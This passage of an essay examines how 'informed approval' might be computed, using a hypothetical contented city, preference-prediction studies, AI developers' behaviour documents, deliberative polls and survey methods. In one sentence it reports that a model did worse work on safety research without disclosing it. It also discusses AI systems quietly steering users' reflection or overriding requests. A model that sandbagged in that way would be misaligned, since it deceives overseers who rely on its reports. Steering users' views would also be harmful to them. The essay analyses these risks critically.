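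One compromise is to count future people's objections against a plan but not count their approval in its favour. This rules out the third plan, gives the city no credit for creating easily pleased people, and leaves the present residents to choose broad schooling. But it also rewards removing objections. If the tutors raised the third group of children to love unpleasant work, they would no longer object and the plan would win. A strict version would also forbid almost any future with children in it, since somebody in each generation is likely to wish things had gone differently.

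Tying the standard to the values people have now removes the incentive to manufacture approval. LessWrong's page on extrapolated volition says that if a pill made you want to kill people, killing wouldn't become right, because "right" refers to what your present mind would endorse after extrapolation. By the same reasoning, raising 10,000 people to love chats doesn't make a life of chats good by the present residents' standards. But this approach also puts the present generation in charge of its successors. Yudkowsky himself asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and notes that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

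His answer is to extrapolate people far enough to outgrow such attitudes. That will work if the attitudes rest on mistakes or conflict with what people wish they were like. But the problem of the starting self returns, because a company that runs the schools can delay the extrapolation until it has raised many of the people whose wishes count.

### What more information could settle

Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to remove disagreements that come from different guesses about facts or from poor reasoning. Suppose the 600 gave the full council only 2 points because they thought it would take three evenings a week, when it would take one a month. If learning this raises their score to 7, every resident prefers the full council to both alternatives, and all four rules choose it.

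He also thinks kind wishes will add up while hostile ones cancel out. Two groups who hate each other want opposite things, but people who love everyone, as he says Gandhi did, want the same things. This is encouraging, but goodwill alone won't settle every dispute. Nadia may want the best for Ines and sincerely believe that includes a turn on the council. But if the 600 simply dislike meetings, their score will stay at 2 however much they know.

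Information can even make agreement harder. Arbital describes two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree to let an AI work it out by a sound method, and notes that such an agreement is easier to reach before anyone has seen the answer. The city's two groups might likewise agree on a voting rule behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, but once fully informed, the 600 have a reason to insist on majority rule and the 400 have a reason to insist on adding up points.

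Better forecasts could show how many children would be born in the next generation under each plan, what they would want and how satisfied they would be. The forecasts could also reveal that a company was planning to raise customers after promising to raise independent citizens. But two residents who accept the same forecast can still disagree about whether the contentment of 10,000 people is a reason to choose the plan that creates them. They can't settle this by asking the people concerned, because they would first have to decide whether to ask the 10,000 or the 1,000 who would be born under another plan.

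## Who would compute informed approval

Someone has to find out what the 600 and the 400 would want if they were informed before anyone can add up those preferences, and no resident has ever been fully informed. An AI could estimate the preferences from a model of each person, but the company that trained the AI would then determine much of the answer. Residents could gradually work it out for themselves, or a random sample of them could study the question together and vote.

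### An AI that predicts the verdict

Under coherent extrapolated volition, a superintelligence would compute informed approval, but a city could try a modest version now. An AI would build a model of Nadia from everything she has said, chosen and rated, add the facts she lacks, and report what she would want if she knew them. It could do this for every resident overnight.

AI systems are fairly good at the first half of the job, modelling people as they are. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The model's answers matched the real person's about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about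 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers.

Other results are less impressive. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) built a simulated twin of each participant from answers to hundreds of questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two findings are compatible, because a model can get many survey answers right by predicting what most people say, but telling Nadia from Ines requires predicting how each of them differs from most people.

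That is difficult even for something as simple as which chatbot answers a person likes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much they cared about seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Length, which the survey did not mention, had the strongest association with the ratings. Among answers to the same message, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale.

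People's stated priorities were related to their ratings. Those who cared most about a quality gave relatively higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it. But they didn't reliably favour answers that scored higher on a textual measure of that quality, such as the number of figures and names for factuality. They seem to have known roughly what they wanted without knowing which features of an answer made it seem to have that quality.

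Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two answers each person would rate higher. The most useful personal information improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of what people like in general improved it by 1.11. The gain from personal information was small partly because the typical participant had only six conversations. A company with years of someone's chats has much more data. Still, Chen and colleagues cite a follow-up that recruited 530 of the same people two years later and found only marginal gains from training a model on an individual's own preferences.

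An AI could ask people what matters to them, but they may not know. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people saw pairs of emails and chose which one they would rather have an AI draft. They later ranked urgency as the most important feature, although it had made no overall difference to their choices. The effort of writing the email had mattered most. A rule based on their rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted all four features equally and 61.3% for a rule based on their behaviour.

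Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, but that is too strong, because participants ranked effort almost as high as urgency (an average rank of 2.18 against 2.06, where 1 is the top rank). Even the best rule was only about six points better than always guessing the more common choice.

These studies are also an imperfect guide to informed approval, because both count a prediction as correct if it matches what people chose. An informed verdict is supposed to differ from those choices wherever they rest on ignorance. Suppose a man says he cares about accuracy but gives his highest ratings to long answers full of mistakes. A model trained on his ratings will predict his next rating better than a model based on what he said, but it will probably be worse at predicting what he would think once someone pointed out the mistakes.

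Predicting people's actual answers more accurately doesn't remove this difficulty. Two models might both predict every vote Nadia has ever cast, yet disagree about how she would vote after reading the developers' private records. Her voting history can't show which is right. Anyone can check a model's predictions about Nadia's present views by asking her, but no one can ask a version of her who has read the records.

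The simplest way to capture an AI predictor would be to control what the modelled residents learn. The AI might also do the job badly for reasons of its own. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

### What the developer decides

Before a model can estimate anyone's informed verdict, someone has to define "informed". *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) points out that preferences don't determine what full information includes, or which conditions, such as addiction, should disqualify a choice. People who want to correct preferences have to bring in value judgments from elsewhere. Choosing the questions also takes judgment, because there are infinitely many comparisons to ask about. In the contented city, the developers could ask residents to choose between two kinds of video, or between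 videos and a seat on the council.

Edelman and colleagues would have AI systems record people's values in a more structured form, including the reasons behind them. A system could then try to tell whether a person would endorse a change of mind after deliberation or had drifted because of pressure or manipulation. The record would at least preserve evidence that is missing from a rating. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

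Developers already ask their models to guess what people would think on reflection. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. It says that reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if she has said that she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on Claude isn't in her interest.

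Under the constitution, Claude should also not assume too much about what users "really" want, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but should still try to fix it the user's way.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that comes closest to informed approval. Under this passage, GPT should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think more deliberately. If she is about to send an angry email, GPT can mention that she might regret it. But it must not treat its prediction of what she would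 eventually decide as a decision she has already made. The Spec applies the same approach to instructions from developers and OpenAI.

Suppose Ruth, the schoolteacher who wants praise every evening, turns to one of these assistants. Under the Model Spec, GPT could tell her that she might get more from a colleague who had watched the lesson, and leave the choice to her. Claude could do the same. Under its constitution, Claude should also avoid fostering reliance that isn't in her genuine interest, so its guess about what she would endorse on reflection may affect how warmly it replies or whether it suggests talking again tomorrow. Ruth may never notice a change in tone, and if she doesn't, she can't dispute it as she could a suggestion.

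Both companies are probably right not to let the guess override the user. Suppose people would regret 50 of every 1,000 requests on reflection, and a model flags 80% of those but also 10% of the rest. It will flag 40 requests correctly and 95 incorrectly, so about 70% of its flags will be mistaken. If the model only warns the user, each mistake wastes a few seconds of their time. If it refuses or quietly alters every request it flags, it will interfere with 95 requests that users wouldn't have regretted in order to prevent 40 that they would.

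Because the companies publish these documents, outsiders can compare them with what the models do. OpenAI has also released a set of tests that measure how well models follow the Spec. Such a test can show whether a model tells the writer of the angry email that she might regret sending it, but not whether she would have regretted it. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports OpenAI as saying that its current models don't yet fully meet the new version.

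The wording is also open to interpretation. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend that Anthropic tie the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law. That would give critics a fixed standard for some of those terms, but the Universal Declaration of Human Rights doesn't specify how long a person must reflect.

A developer has an obvious motive to interpret the terms in its own favour. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that Claude is central to the company's commercial success, so the company that trains Claude to guess which kinds of reliance people would endorse also earns more when they rely on it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. It also says that training models to obey or refuse instructions according to OpenAI's own view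 of what is good for society would mean adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. This is a good reason to leave decisions to users, but a company still makes some moral judgments on their behalf when it trains a model to bring up some possible regrets and pass over others.

### Reflecting in small steps

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, has suggested a way for people to work out more of what they would approve of if informed themselves. A person would think for a short time in safe conditions, then choose which slightly better-informed version of herself should continue the thinking. That version would do the same, and so on.

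Nadia might spend a day reading about the council. That evening she would decide whether to trust tomorrow's Nadia to continue, and whether to spend tomorrow reading the developers' records or talking with Ines. After a year she would give her verdict on the city. She would never have to accept advice from a stranger with vastly greater powers, because each day's Nadia would only have to trust the next day's. She could also check each step, and if she kept a diary, other people could read it.

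But the contented city also developed in small steps, and its residents went on voting to keep the system. A defender of Christiano's method can answer that the residents didn't know what was changing, whereas Nadia sees each day's reading and can refuse it. This difference is important, but it depends on who supplies the reading. If the city's system recommends the books and finds people for her to talk to, it could lead her to any view through daily steps that she finds acceptable.

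Small risks also add up. If Nadia has a 1% chance each day of accepting a persuasive but bad argument, her chance of getting through a year without accepting one is 0.99^365, or about 2.5%. She may notice some of her mistakes later, so the final result could be much better than this suggests. But if she accepts a bad argument for distrusting her critics, she would be less likely to correct that mistake.

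No resident can spend a thousand years reflecting, so an AI would have to simulate any long series of steps. The city would then depend on the AI's predictions again. The advantage is that the AI would have to show the steps from the present Nadia to the informed one, so residents could look for the first step they disagreed with.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system, tested on 30 people, that shows what a single step might look like. In the first experiment, 21 participants watched a simulated farm worker pick apples near other workers and judged whether it behaved respectfully. A language model read their comments, guessed which features they were relying on and suggested others to consider. The participants replied, and a language model then used the whole conversation to predict their judgments of new cases. The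 second experiment used the same method with nine people judging dilemmas about self-driving cars.

The conversations improved the predictions. Balanced accuracy, which corrects for one answer being more common than the other, rose from 59% to 68% on the farm, and ordinary accuracy rose from 53% to 65% for the cars. These results are encouraging for conversations of about fifteen minutes, especially since the system ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model. A simpler method reached 79% for the cars, but it learned from 30 labelled examples per person, while the conversational system had six. Reflection therefore seems to help most when a system has little data.

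Some participants changed their definition of respect because of what the system suggested. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well be. But participants labelled the test cases after the conversation, so the system was predicting the judgments of people it had just influenced. If it persuades someone that respect means not stepping on a neighbour's plot, and then predicts that she will use that definition, its prediction will be right whether it helped her find her own view or gave her a new one.

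### Letting the public deliberate

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a group of people become better informed together. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, send the participants a briefing that people on different sides have reviewed, and bring them together for a few days. Participants discuss the issues in small moderated groups and question experts with opposing views, then answer the same survey again.

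The changes can be large. In September 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend near Dallas at an event called America in One Room. Among the Republicans taking part, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to come legally fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for government-funded bonds for newborn children fell from 62% to 21%. The organisers surveyed a control group who didn't attend, so the week's news is unlikely to explain changes of this size.

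This produces a verdict from real people rather than a prediction of one. Anyone can read the briefing, watch recordings of the sessions and count the answers, and a sceptic can repeat the exercise with a new sample. If two groups of residents met separately and both came to favour restoring the council, it would be hard to attribute the result to one charismatic participant.

It is less clear what changed people's minds. They heard new facts, but they also met polite strangers from the other party and spent a weekend being taken seriously. Some may have moved towards whatever seemed reasonable to the group. A supporter of deliberation can reply that hearing from people affected by a policy is one of the best ways to understand it, and that the ideal always included vivid understanding. That reply is fair if participants mostly respond to what the others tell them, but weaker if they are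 responding to how much they like one another.

Whoever writes the briefing or chooses the moderators could steer the process toward the result they want. Reviewers from different sides can catch a slanted briefing, but they can't add records the developers have kept private. A few days is also a short time to recover an ambition that faded over twenty years.

### Estimating informed opinion from surveys

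Political scientists have also tried to calculate what the public would think if it knew more, without informing anyone. Larry Bartels, in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), used surveys from six American presidential elections between 1972 and 1992. The interviewers had rated how well informed each respondent seemed. Bartels estimated the voting patterns of well-informed people from each social background, then predicted how everyone else would have voted if they had voted like well-informed people of the same background.

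To apply the same calculation to the contented city, suppose that 1,000 residents take a quiz about how the old council worked and 200 do well.

| Age group | Residents | Number who did well | Want the council, among those who did badly | Want the council, among those who did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over forty | 400 | 100 | 40% | 70% |
| Forty or under | 600 | 100 | 10% | 30% |

Of the 1,000 residents, 270 want the council back. If everyone over forty supported it at the same rate as the well-informed people in that group, 280 of them would want it. The same calculation for the younger group gives 180. Estimated informed support is therefore 460 out of 1,000, or 46%, compared with actual support of 27%.

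Bartels found that full information would have changed an individual's probability of voting for a given candidate by about ten percentage points on average. Many, but not all, of these changes cancelled out across the electorate. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. Scott Althaus applied a similar method to policy opinions, using factual quizzes instead of the interviewers' ratings. He found that informed opinion typically differed from actual opinion by around six or seven points, enough to change which side had the majority on some questions.

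Anyone with the survey data can repeat these estimates cheaply. Their weakness is that no respondent learns anything during the study. Residents who wanted a council may have studied how it worked because they wanted one, in which case teaching the others would have less effect than the estimate implies. Researchers can adjust for age, income and education, but probably not for everything that makes a person curious about politics.

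The method also needs survey answers from people who are already informed. If no resident has seen the developers' records, the surveys can't show how seeing them would change people's opinions. And if the system taught the well-informed residents too, it may have shaped the opinions used to estimate what everyone else would think if informed.

A deliberative poll avoids the first problem because it informs people and asks them again. Ideally, a researcher would use both methods on the same question. If the statistical estimate were 46% and 45% of a random sample of residents approved after a week's deliberation, both figures would be more believable. If 80% of the sample approved, something about the deliberation other than the facts may have changed people's minds, or the quiz may have tested the wrong facts.

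### Checking a verdict that nobody gives

Nobody will ever meet the fully informed Nadia, so nobody can compare her predicted verdict with her actual one. Railton also warns that informing a person may alter the interests the investigator hoped to measure. An evaluator can still test parts of the prediction.

One way to test the AI's predictions is to reveal a fact that people didn't have. Before the city publishes the developers' records, the AI would have to predict each resident's reaction to them. The city would then show the records to a random half of the residents and ask everyone again whether to keep the system. Suppose the AI predicted that support would fall from 100% to 60% among those who saw the records, but it falls only to 95%. The AI was wrong about how residents would react to this fact, which gives the city a reason to distrust its other predictions.

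A success would be weaker evidence than a failure. An AI that correctly predicts the effect of one document might still be wrong about the effect of a thousand facts together, particularly if their order matters. People who skim a report also haven't imagined its contents vividly. The test leaves out any fact that nobody has discovered or that the developers have hidden. It also measures how present residents react, but can't show whether twenty years under the system have dulled their reaction.

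Deliberative polls allow a more demanding test. The AI could read each participant's answers from the first day and predict their answers on the last. This would show whether it can tell who will change their minds after a week of information and discussion. If it couldn't, its claims about what the same people would want after learning everything would deserve little trust.

Another test is to ask people again later, which helps to separate lasting wants from moods. Answers always vary somewhat, so an evaluator shouldn't read much into a small shift. When Joon Sung Park and colleagues surveyed Americans twice, two weeks apart, people changed about one in five of their answers.

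Asking again can also change the answer. *Confirmation prompts can change subscription choices, but add checkout friction* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a field experiment in which customers who had chosen a subscription had to confirm it or switch. The prompt raised the share choosing the annual plan by more than eight percentage points. In a separate test at a retailer, a similar prompt reduced the original purchases. Some of these customers may have had useful second thoughts, but others may have taken the prompt as a hint that they had chosen badly. A company that knows how a prompt changes people's choices can use it wherever it helps sales and call the result a considered choice.

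Getting the same answer again may only show that an influence has lasted. If an AI tutor had conditioned Ruth as a small child, she would ask for praise this year and next year. Asking again would also do little for the satisfied but misinformed users in Sharma and colleagues' data, unless something had corrected their beliefs in the meantime.

An evaluator could also ask several AI models for the same prediction and see whether they agree. Suppose two models each have a 70% chance of correctly predicting whether Nadia would want the council back. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right 49% of the time and both be wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they will be right about 84% of the time (49 out of 58). But if both models always make the same mistakes, they will agree every time and still be right only 70% of the time.

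Models from different companies may well share mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text and their developers train them in similar ways. Those trained on ratings probably share some bias toward long and agreeable answers. An evaluator can estimate how far the models' mistakes overlap by testing them on questions whose answers later become known, such as how participants vote at the end of a deliberative poll. The overlap might be quite different for the full counterfactual, whose answer never becomes known. In the contented city, every model would also have to learn about the residents from twenty years of conversations that the same system had shaped. Even models from rival companies could then agree that Nadia loves her quiet evenings because the system taught her to say so.
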